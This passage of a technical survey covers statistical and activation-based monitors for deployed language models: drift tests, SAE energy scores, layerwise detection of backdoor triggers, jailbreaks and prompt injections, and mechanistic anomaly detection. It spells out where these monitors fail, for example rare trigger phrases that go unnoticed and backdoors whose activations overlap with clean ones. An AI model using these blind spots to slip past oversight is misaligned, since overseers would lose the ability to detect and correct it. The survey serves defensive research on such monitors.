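By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains that these limits have no statistical basis, because the PSI expected by chance depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories. When nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sample sizes, follows the same chi-squared distribution as G. With ten categories and 200 prompts in each sample, unchanged traffic would exceed 0.10 about 35% of the time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also found, in simulated monitoring of income data, that PSI often gave false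 alarms for batches of fewer than about 200 records.

PSI is also undefined when a category is empty in one sample, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. This is a problem for monitoring, since the developer is looking for types of request that the evaluation never included. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which remains defined because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

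### An example with 3,000 prompts

Ba illustrates the procedure with simulated data from a bank's language model. A classifier sorts prompts into five categories, and each category's share of 20,000 past prompts serves as the reference. The bank receives 3,000 new prompts in one week.

| Category | Reference share | Expected (E) | Observed (O) | O ln(O/E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance inquiry | 25% | 750 | 1,200 | 564 |
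| Transaction | 20% | 600 | 750 | 167 |
| Dispute | 20% | 600 | 510 | −83 |
| Information | 20% | 600 | 330 | −197 |
| Other | 15% | 450 | 210 | −160 |

Ba treats the reference shares as exact, so only the deployment half of the formula remains. The last column adds up to 291, and G is twice that, or 582. With four degrees of freedom, the threshold at the 5% level is 9.49, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Much of the change is in balance inquiries, which rose from 25% to 40% of the traffic and account for nearly half of the column's total when the signs are ignored.

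Ba gives the PSI as 0.061, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb, but the counts give 0.201, a moderate change. The rule does fail in Ba's second example, which compares two weeks of 5,000 prompts each. Balance inquiries rose from 25% to 33%, and the PSI is only 0.036, but G is about 90. With samples of this size, even a PSI of 0.004 is significant. A significant result can therefore reflect a very small change, and Ba advises reporting the size of the shift and the categories responsible along with the p-value.

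Treating the reference as exact makes false alarms more common. With 20,000 reference prompts and 3,000 new ones, chance variation in the reference raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. If the samples were the same size, the rate would be about 31%. The two-sample formula avoids this error.

Templates distort these tests as well as the coverage estimates, and templated requests dominate the traffic in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. If the bank's prompts came in groups of ten from the same template, and so in the same category, the 3,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 300. Dividing G by ten gives 58, which is still far above the threshold, but a smaller shift could no longer be significant. The company's team replaces the variable parts of each prompt with a placeholder and groups the near-identical results, and a monitor could count templates the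 same way. Repeating the test every week also increases the chance of a false alarm.

### How well measured shift tracks performance

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied whether natural changes in prompts are associated with worse answers. They took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with OpenAI models, and divided them by date, location and user group. They grouped users by how early they had joined and how many prompts they sent per day. From these divisions they built 27 training sets and fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each, which gave 81 models.

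They then created 192 settings in which a model had to answer prompts from a later period, another group or another place. In each setting, a rival fine-tuned on matching data answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The study compares samples of 1,000 prompts with four measures of shift:

- MAUVE sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares how often each sample falls into each cluster. A score near 1 means that the samples are very similar.
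- The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as representative of the training prompts as a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 if nothing has changed.
- Perplexity measures how surprising the new prompts are to the fine-tuned model, so a higher score means more shift.
- BLEU measures the overlap in sequences of one to four tokens, so a lower score means more shift.

| What differed | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity score | BLEU | Lost to rival | Beat rival |
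|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |

Shift and losses both grew as the gap in time widened, and Seegmiller and Preum report a correlation but no coefficient. The relationship is much weaker across the three types of change. User groups had the smallest shift on all four measures, yet the models lost almost as often as across locations. For shifts over time, a MAUVE score of 0.54 went with an average loss rate of 44%, but the same score went with a loss rate of 77% when a model trained on prompts from Tokyo answered prompts from California. No single MAUVE threshold would separate harmless shifts from damaging ones. Perplexity did worst, since its score for user groups was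 slightly below its score for random samples.

Some features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. In the time-based settings, the rival's training data covered the earlier months as well as the later ones, which may explain why the two models were closer. Part of the shift between locations may be a change of language, because one of the Paris prompts is in French even though the data was supposed to be in English. The loss rate measures how often a specialised rival did better, so a model could lose 87% of comparisons and still give acceptable answers.

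Of the measures Seegmiller and Preum used, only BLEU is computed from the inputs alone. They took their embeddings from the last layer of the language model they were studying and calculated perplexity from its predictions. A separate embedding model might produce different scores.

### Scoring single prompts

A developer can judge a single prompt, rather than a whole batch, by measuring how typical it is of the reference prompts in an embedding space. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect harmful text without training on harmful examples. Its reference set is about 40,000 ordinary prompts from three public collections.

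Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector, and the method calculates four features from each vector's nearest neighbours. Two of these features record whether the new prompt falls inside the neighbourhood of any reference prompt, and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. The other two record whether any reference prompts fall inside the new prompt's neighbourhood, and what share of them do. The method fits a statistical model to the twelve features of ordinary prompts and flags new prompts that fit it poorly.

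The new prompt's own neighbourhood depends on the other prompts under test, so its score can change from batch to batch. A live monitor would need to fix the comparison batch or leave out the features based on that neighbourhood.

On six collections of toxic text, the better of two versions reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. At a threshold that caught 95% of the toxic texts, it wrongly flagged 2% to 19% of ordinary prompts. These results may partly reflect genre, because several of the toxic collections are social media posts, while the reference texts are instructions to an assistant. On XSTest, whose harmful questions closely resemble harmless ones, the AUROC fell to 0.58 for one version and 0.68 for the other. It was about 0.5 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, where even the preferred answers contain a lot of profanity.

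Some disguised requests were easier to detect. Ganguly and colleagues also tried an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, and the method detected these requests with an AUROC of 0.98.

To look for untested inputs, a developer would use the evaluation prompts as the reference set instead of ordinary prompts. The score would measure how far a new prompt is from anything in the evaluation. A modest reference set may be enough, since the method reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 reference prompts. But the method would probably have missed the maritime question that triggered the recipe model of Dubiński and colleagues, because nothing about that question is unusual.

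### Strengths and blind spots

Input tests need only the prompts, so a company that uses a model through an API can run them, as can an outside auditor with access to the logs. Their results are also easy to explain. A product manager can check a rise in balance inquiries by reading some of them, but would find it much harder to check a change along one direction in a model's activations.

The reference also remains usable when the developer updates the model. Detectors built on a model's own embeddings lack this advantage because they typically rely on the new version producing nearly the same embeddings as the old one (*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, 2026). An input test has a similar weakness only if somebody changes the separate embedding model or classifier, which the developer can prevent by keeping a fixed copy.

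The most serious blind spot is a rare trigger in otherwise ordinary text. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a phrase like Gaperon's three Latin words, and the traffic otherwise matches the reference. A week of 3,000 prompts would contain about three triggers. The count in a category with a 20% share normally varies by about 22 prompts from week to week, so a change of three would go unnoticed.

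A classifier does little better when the developer judges it by overall accuracy. Even one that recognised the trigger perfectly would be right only 50.05% of the time, because it would have to guess on all the other prompts. The developer would need about 2.7 million held-out prompts for an even chance of a significant result. Counting the exact phrase would reveal the trigger with far fewer prompts, but the developer would have to know the phrase already.

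Input tests also miss changes in anything the developer leaves out of the representation. Seegmiller and Preum analysed only the first message of each conversation. A monitor built the same way would miss later user messages, new tools, and changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), any of which can change how the model processes the same question. The developer can record the system prompt version and the tool list and check them for changes directly, without statistics. Search results and tool outputs differ with every request, so they have to be part of the representation.

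Input tests also miss changes caused by model updates. New weights can change the computation on every prompt while the prompts stay the same. An input test will then correctly show no shift, even though the old evaluation results no longer apply to the model in use.

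## Scoring inputs by the model's activations

A model's activations can reveal changes that input tests miss, such as a rare trigger or an update to the model's weights. The detector compares the activations on each new prompt with those on the reference set, and gives the prompt a high score if the two are far apart. This method requires access to the model's internals, but no examples of the behaviour that worries the developer.

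### Choosing a token and a layer

A 32-layer model produces 16,000 activation vectors for a 500-token prompt, so the developer has to decide which ones to use. A common choice is the last token of the prompt. Attention lets this position draw on all the earlier ones, and the model starts its answer from there, so a detector can score the prompt before the model writes anything. But the detector will miss any computation that doesn't affect the last token's activations at the chosen layer.

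The developer can instead average over all tokens, as Suresh and colleagues did for texts with typos throughout. As with feature counts, an average can hide a brief change such as Gaperon's trigger. Using the highest token score avoids this, but long prompts then tend to score higher because they have more tokens, so the developer should compare prompts of similar length.

The best layer for detecting an anomaly depends on the model and the kind of anomaly. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, planted backdoors in four models and measured how well each layer separated triggered prompts from clean ones. In Gemma-2 9B, the best layer was in the last third of layers for 11 of 14 backdoors. In Llama-3 8B, the best layer was in the middle third for 7 of 14, and ranged from layer 3 to layer 29. Jailbreaks,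 which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, stood out most in layers 0 to 5. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to process, stood out most in layers 9 to 25. A developer who picks the layer that works best on known attacks could miss other kinds of anomaly.

### Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so straight-line distance from the mean is a poor measure of how unusual a prompt is. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of its normal variation. For an activation vector x, it is

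d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

where μ is the mean of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A prompt 10 units from the mean along the more variable direction has a distance of 1. A prompt 5 units from the mean along the less variable direction has a distance of 5, although it is closer in a straight line.

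Using the covariance also helps detect unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt on which both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of 1.0, but a prompt on which one is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below has a distance of 4.5.

The difficulty is in estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 activations. With only 1,000 evaluation items, the sample covariance S shows no variation at all in at least 3,097 directions, so nobody can invert it. Shrinkage solves this by blending S with a simpler matrix:

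Σ = (1 − α)S + αvI

where v is the average variance of the activations, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least αv. A widely used method by Ledoit and Wolf chooses α from the data. A cheaper option is the diagonal version, which keeps the variance of each activation and ignores how they vary together.

### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction error

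Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as a single oval cloud. But activations from an evaluation of mathematics problems and medical questions might form two separate clouds, with the mean in the empty space between them. A prompt whose activations fell near that mean would get a distance near zero even though it resembled neither group.

Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this problem by using the distance from the new prompt to its k-th closest reference item. Setting k to 10, for instance, prevents a single odd evaluation item from making a strange prompt look normal. The developer has to store every reference vector, but 10,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers take about 82 megabytes at two bytes per number.

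*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours on image classifiers. For a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.894 across eight collections of unfamiliar images, and nearest neighbours reached 0.874. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.740 and nearest neighbours 0.872. Neither method is reliably better, and the ranking could differ again for language models.

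An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also serve as the score, and using it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of the reference activations. However, autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar activations well, so a low error is weak evidence that the computation is familiar.

### Combining all the layers

Min and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by combining all of them, in a method called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). It uses the change from one layer to the next at the last token of the prompt:

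δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ. Because the residual stream is a running total, δ_ℓ is what a single layer added to it. Of 16 signals that the team tried on Llama-3, this one separated triggered prompts from clean ones best on average.

The method first calculates a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each layer,

s_ℓ = √{ Σ_j [ (δ_ℓj − μ_ℓj) / σ_ℓj ]² }

where μ_ℓj and σ_ℓj are the mean and standard deviation of the j-th number in δ_ℓ over 200 clean prompts. It then converts each s_ℓ into a z-score, z_ℓ, so that all layers are on the same scale. Finally, it treats the z-scores as a new vector z and calculates its Mahalanobis distance:

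D = √[ (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) ]

where z̄ is the average of z over the clean prompts and P is the inverse of their shrunken covariance. For a 32-layer model this covariance has only 528 distinct entries, which is why 200 prompts can be enough. D can be high when several layers are each slightly unusual, and also when a layer's score is unusually low.

D² tends to be lower for examples used to fit the covariance than for new ones, so a threshold set directly from those examples would be too low. With 200 examples, 32 normally distributed scores and no shrinkage, D² would average about 32 on the examples used in the fit and about 39 on new ones. Min and colleagues therefore leave out one example at a time, fit the covariance to the other 199, and compute D² for the example they left out. They set the threshold so that 10% of these D² values exceed it.

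They tested LCF on 56 backdoors, which combined four models, seven kinds of trigger and two bad behaviours.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 9.4% (4.2% without one backdoor) | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% (1.3% without one backdoor) | 15.7% |

The lower figures in brackets leave out one backdoor on each of two models, where LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. These models also showed the bad behaviour on clean prompts, so the activations of clean and triggered prompts nearly overlapped. The misses are failures for a safety monitor but not for a detector of untested computation, because the mechanism was already in the reference set. An evaluation on those clean prompts could have revealed the behaviour directly.

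Combining layers can also weaken a clear signal. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5 14B, a single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but the combined score missed 10% of the triggered prompts.

On models without backdoors, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks based on a well-known role-play template, and every prompt injection written as ordinary text. Among programming questions, it flagged 43% of malicious code injections on Llama-3 and all of them on Qwen2.5 14B. It also flagged harmful requests that had no jailbreak wording, 27% of them on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. On Qwen2.5 14B, LCF may therefore be reacting largely to the harmful subject, which would also distinguish these prompts from the clean instructions in the reference set.

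The false alarm rate exceeded the 10% target throughout, reaching 22% in the jailbreak tests. At 15%, a service that receives 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would flag 1,500 of them. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of clean prompts. Their procedure may add to it, because it leaves out each example only at the final step, after that example has helped set the averages for each layer.

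The reference prompts also have to match the task. A general set of instructions did not work for email or programming. If a developer used evaluation items as the reference prompts, the detector would probably flag much ordinary traffic on subjects the evaluation did not cover.

### The SAE energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error with the rarity of the active SAE features. They reasoned that an SAE would reconstruct unfamiliar activations poorly, need more features to describe them, or both. Their energy score is

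F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ_i z_i ln[ (1 − p_i) / p_i ]

Here D is the SAE's matrix of feature directions, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in the training data. A feature active 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one active 0.1% of the time has a weight of 6.9. A feature active half the time has a weight of zero, and features active more often than that lower the score.

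Suppose the reconstruction error is 1.5 times the median, a feature with a frequency of 10% has a strength of 2, and another with a frequency of 0.1% has a strength of 0.5. The score is then 1.5 + 2 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 6.9 = 9.35. The common feature contributes more than the rare one because it is four times as strong.

These weights have a basis in probability. Let a_i be 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it is not. If features were active independently of each other, the negative log-probability of a whole pattern would be

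−ln P(a) = Σ_i a_i ln[ (1 − p_i) / p_i ] − Σ_i ln(1 − p_i)

The last sum is the same for every prompt, so if every active feature had a strength of 1, the feature part of the energy score would rank prompts by how improbable their features are. Because the formula treats features as independent, a combination of common features gets a low score even if no evaluation item tested them together.

### Tests of the energy score

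Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find inputs unlike their training data, so Suresh and colleagues ran their main typo tests on a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 trained only on clean stories. They made every character a separate token so that a typo could not change how the text was split. They put one typo in each affected word by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitals. The number of active features in layer 6 rose almost linearly with the share of affected words.

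The average energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so the score also responds to style. The team then measured how well three scores distinguished clean stories from altered ones:

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
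| Entropy (the model's uncertainty) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average caught 99.8% of altered stories and flagged 2.3% of clean ones. Raising it to three standard deviations cut false alarms to 0.2% and detection to 88.6%. These are good results for a very large change. The score's advantage over Mahalanobis distance is modest, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated on stories with typos in 20% of words, so using both might catch more altered stories.

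The score gave nearly identical results with SAEs that started from different random weights, even though such SAEs learn different individual features. Detectors built on different layers also agreed closely about which stories had typos in 80% of words. Heavy typos probably disrupt every layer, which would explain why the choice of layer mattered less here than for the backdoors in Min and colleagues' study.

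Llama 3.1 8B was probably trained on text with many typos, and its scores for clean and altered stories overlapped more. Typos sharply reduced its accuracy on MMLU but had a smaller effect on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that may have appeared in training data. With typos in 75% of words, accuracy on MMLU-CF fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of active features rose by about 10%. Part of the fall on MMLU may therefore come from typos disrupting the model's recall of memorised questions. Neither experiment shows that the extra features caused the errors.

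The link to bad behaviour was weaker than the link to typos. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded. A detector that used only the number of extra active features distinguished successful from unsuccessful prompts with 67.8% accuracy. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Choosing the features this way guarantees some difference, but successful prompts also activated more features overall.

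A further experiment suggests that these internal states affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. The team fine-tuned Llama to move its features on successful jailbreaks towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and the model refused harmless requests no more often than before.

### Using the evaluation set as the reference

The published energy score measures an input's distance from the SAE's training data, not from an evaluation, because both s and p_i come from that data. For Llama, the data was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. If role play is common in those conversations, a role-play prompt will get a low score even if the developer evaluated the model only on mathematics.

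A developer could adapt the score by estimating both quantities on the evaluation items. This is an illustration and not a tested method. If feature i was active in k_i of n items, its frequency could be

p_i = (k_i + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The added 0.5 is a smoothing term that keeps the weight finite for a feature that no item activated. With 10,000 items, a feature active in 10% of them weighs 2.2, one active in 0.1% weighs 6.9, and one never active weighs about 9.9. With only 500 items, a feature that is never active weighs 6.9, because its absence from a small evaluation is less surprising.

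An SAE processes one token at a time, so a feature's frequency per token is much lower than its frequency per item. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would appear in about 39% of 500-token prompts if its appearances were independent. If the developer measures frequency per item, the score should also use one value per feature for each new prompt, such as the feature's highest strength on any token.

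The developer should set the threshold using evaluation items left out of the frequency estimates. If only one item out of 10,000 activates a feature, including that item in the count reduces the feature's weight from 9.9 to 8.8, so the item looks more familiar than it would in deployment.

One unseen feature may still change the total too little to be noticed. The average energy score for clean stories in Llama was 771.8, so if the adapted scores were of similar size, an unseen feature with a strength of 1 would raise the total by little more than 1%. The developer could record the largest single contribution as well as the sum, and list any unseen features that a prompt activates.

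### Familiar features at unusual strengths

Work on image classifiers shows that an unfamiliar input need not activate new features. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE on the summary vector that a vision transformer produces for each image. They recorded the average strength of every feature for each of 1,000 classes. Unfamiliar images that the classifier mistook for plant pots tended to activate the usual plant-pot features, but more weakly and more evenly than images of real plant pots did.

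Their detector takes the strongest features of the predicted class and compares how the new image and an average image divide their total strength among them. The score is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

where P_i and Q_i are the shares of the total that belong to feature i in the new image and in the class average. If the average image divides its strength 80% to 20% between two features and the new image divides it equally, the score is 0.22. It is zero if the proportions match.

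Checking inputs against a list of features that the evaluation activated would not detect this kind of change, because every active feature would already be on the list. The energy score could even fall, since weaker activation of a feature with a positive weight lowers the total.

Karmacharya and colleagues also compare SAE features with the average for the predicted class, but measure the angle between the two vectors and average the result over several layers. On the vision transformer, the average AUROC was 0.924, versus 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, it was 0.896, barely above the 0.893 of the best older method. Some changes were easiest to detect in the final layer and others in earlier ones, much as Min and colleagues found in language models. A prompt to a chatbot has no predicted class, so a developer would need a substitute, such as the type of task.

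### Results on misaligned answers

Detecting typos or unfamiliar images is easier than detecting misaligned behaviour in a language model. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance on a model's activations was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark of anomaly detectors that covers seven kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is a relative ranking, so the strongest baseline may not have caught most of the failures. On MOOD, a related benchmark from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a safety classifier combined with Mahalanobis distance caught more failures than the classifier alone but flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

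SAE features have not shown a clear advantage on this problem. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a detector based on the SAE features of Llama 3.1 performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The team found the overall results discouraging because the detectors could not reliably flag anomalies in some tasks where the model clearly behaved abnormally.

Detectors that learn from examples of bad behaviour can do much better. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes linear probes for 18 internal signs of misalignment. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks that differed from their training data, but like the probes for deceptive answers, they had a known target. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* draws a similar contrast with backdoor detectors, which typically assume that a rare word or pattern in the input triggers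 the behaviour.

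## Checking whether the same mechanism produced the output

Activations are indirect evidence of which mechanism produced an output. Two prompts on different topics can produce very different activations even when the same mechanism answers both, and activations may barely change when the mechanism does. Some methods therefore test more directly whether a new output came from the same mechanism as the trusted outputs.

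### Christiano and Xu's proposal

Christiano and Xu set out the idea in ARC's essay about the diamond in the vault. The developer first explains how the model's weights produce a behaviour on trusted data, such as predicting that the diamond will appear safe. The developer then checks whether this explanation also covers the new output. If f(x) is a number that measures the behaviour on input x, and E[f] is its average over the trusted data, the aim is to find out how much of the difference

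f(x*) − E[f]

on a new input x* comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted data.

A real explanation would probably combine many mechanisms, and a few harmful ones may already occur in the trusted data. The essay assumes that harmful mechanisms account for at most a small share ε of the behaviour on this data. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour could then be the complete set of harmless ones. Among these sets, the developer looks for the one that explains the least of the new output, and treats the output as suspicious if that set explains little or none of it.

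Suppose three mechanisms account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The developer can leave out only the smallest and still explain 99% of the cases, so only outputs from that mechanism are suspicious. But if 100 mechanisms account for 1% each, the developer can leave out any one of them, and every ordinary output becomes suspicious. A smaller ε fixes this but requires cleaner trusted data.

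The essay also suggests a way to avoid flagging a clever defence against a robber. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, the two readings agree because the diamond is safe. Tampering can make them agree whether or not it is safe. A detector could therefore check whether the readings agree for the usual reason. ARC set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation. The essay adds that for some other uses, it may be enough to flag every unusual case for human review.

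### Tests on quirky models

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need a model with two mechanisms and a record of which one produced each answer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built "quirky" models for this purpose. These models answer as accurately as they can when a question mentions Alice, but follow a rule that is only sometimes right when the question mentions Bob.

An early detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded by recognising the name. The team then made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each type. A good detector had to flag the Bob-like prompts and accept the Alice-like ones despite their new names and harder questions.

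Some of the detectors used activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much each attention head matters to the answer:

effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∂g/∂a

where a is the head's activation vector, ā is its average, and g is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Activation patching needs a separate run for each head, but this approximation gets all the effects from one set of gradients. It should be closer to the mechanism than raw activations are, because it measures what the model uses to choose its answer.

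Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these average AUROCs across tasks:

| Detector | Judges | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Single prompts | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Single prompts | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Single prompts | 0.850 | 0.730 |
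| Count of unseen SAE features | Single prompts | – | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | Whole batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how tightly the trusted examples cluster around a new prompt with how tightly they cluster around its neighbours. Attribution did slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. In EleutherAI's first report, Mahalanobis distance on activations was the best single-prompt detector, scoring 0.87. EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

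The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
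| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

A developer could not count on the "best" figures, because finding the best detector requires labelled anomalies. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres or science questions, so there was little to detect. It did learn the rule for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly there. The right answer was also "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, a shift that could easily mask the change of character.

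The detectors did not depend on wrong answers. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would differ. This is encouraging because the method is meant to detect a change of mechanism before the behaviour goes wrong. However, the detector may be reacting to the type of name in the prompt rather than the faulty rule.

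Of the methods in these experiments, counting unseen SAE features comes closest to searching for coverage gaps. Its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers, so the two methods worked and failed on the same tasks.

Johnston and colleagues traced much of the variation to how far apart the two kinds of prompt are in activation space:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

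where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each kind of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the prompts together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A developer can't calculate S in advance, because doing so takes examples of the anomaly.

Attribution seems to provide some information that Mahalanobis distance does not. EleutherAI reports that the two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of only 0.60, and that some attribution detectors did substantially better on sentiment in Llama. But simply combining the two kinds of signal did not improve detection.

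The batch detector used all the unlabelled test prompts at once to look for a direction in which they varied more than the trusted prompts did. The experiment favoured this method because Bob-like prompts were common in the test data and those for a given task all used the same faulty rule. In deployment, anomalies may be rare and each may have a different cause. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

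### How functional attribution works

Functional attribution, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, does not use activations at all. It comes from influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects some behaviour of a model. The classical formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. For a model with 2 billion weights, the Hessian has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. It also has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss the same. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many slightly different sets of weights and measuring how the loss and the behaviour vary together.

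Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, used the same idea to compare any two inputs z and z′:

K(z, z′) = Cov_w[ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w) ]

Here ℓ(z; w) is the loss on input z with weights w, and the covariance is over the sampled weights. If two inputs depend on entirely separate weights, their covariance should in theory be zero. The team trained a small transformer to add and divide modulo 97, with separate vocabularies for the two tasks. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. Problems that divide zero by another number formed a small separate group, presumably because the model can answer them without dividing.

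Adam and colleagues did not confirm that the model used separate weights for the two tasks. When they applied the kernel to an image classifier, the most similar images often shared a colour, texture or shape. High similarity can therefore reflect shared content as well as a shared mechanism.

To detect anomalies, Lyons Keenan and colleagues sample weights from

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

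where w* is the trained weights and L(w) is the loss on clean data. The first factor favours weights that still work well on that data, and the second keeps them near w*. The constants β and γ set the strength of each. The sampler starts at w* and takes many small steps, each of which combines a gradient update with random noise. After every step, the team records the model's loss on each trusted input and each new one. The list of losses for one input is its loss trace.

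New inputs have no correct answers attached, so the team measures the loss on the model's own original output. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input's trace and the traces of n trusted inputs:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr(trace of x, trace of z_i)

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four sets of weights. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, because each loss is doubled. An input with losses of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0. The detector flags inputs with low correlations. The team prefers correlation to covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, which can inflate the covariance.

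A plain average would work poorly with a varied reference set. Suppose an evaluation covers 20 unrelated tasks equally, and traces have a correlation of 0.6 within a task and 0 between tasks. An input from one of these tasks would score only 0.03. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also average the correlations within each class and take the highest result. A developer could do the same with types of task, so that an input passes if it resembles any one of them.

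### The flat-direction argument

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why anomalous inputs should have low correlations. For small perturbations, the covariance of two losses is approximately

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

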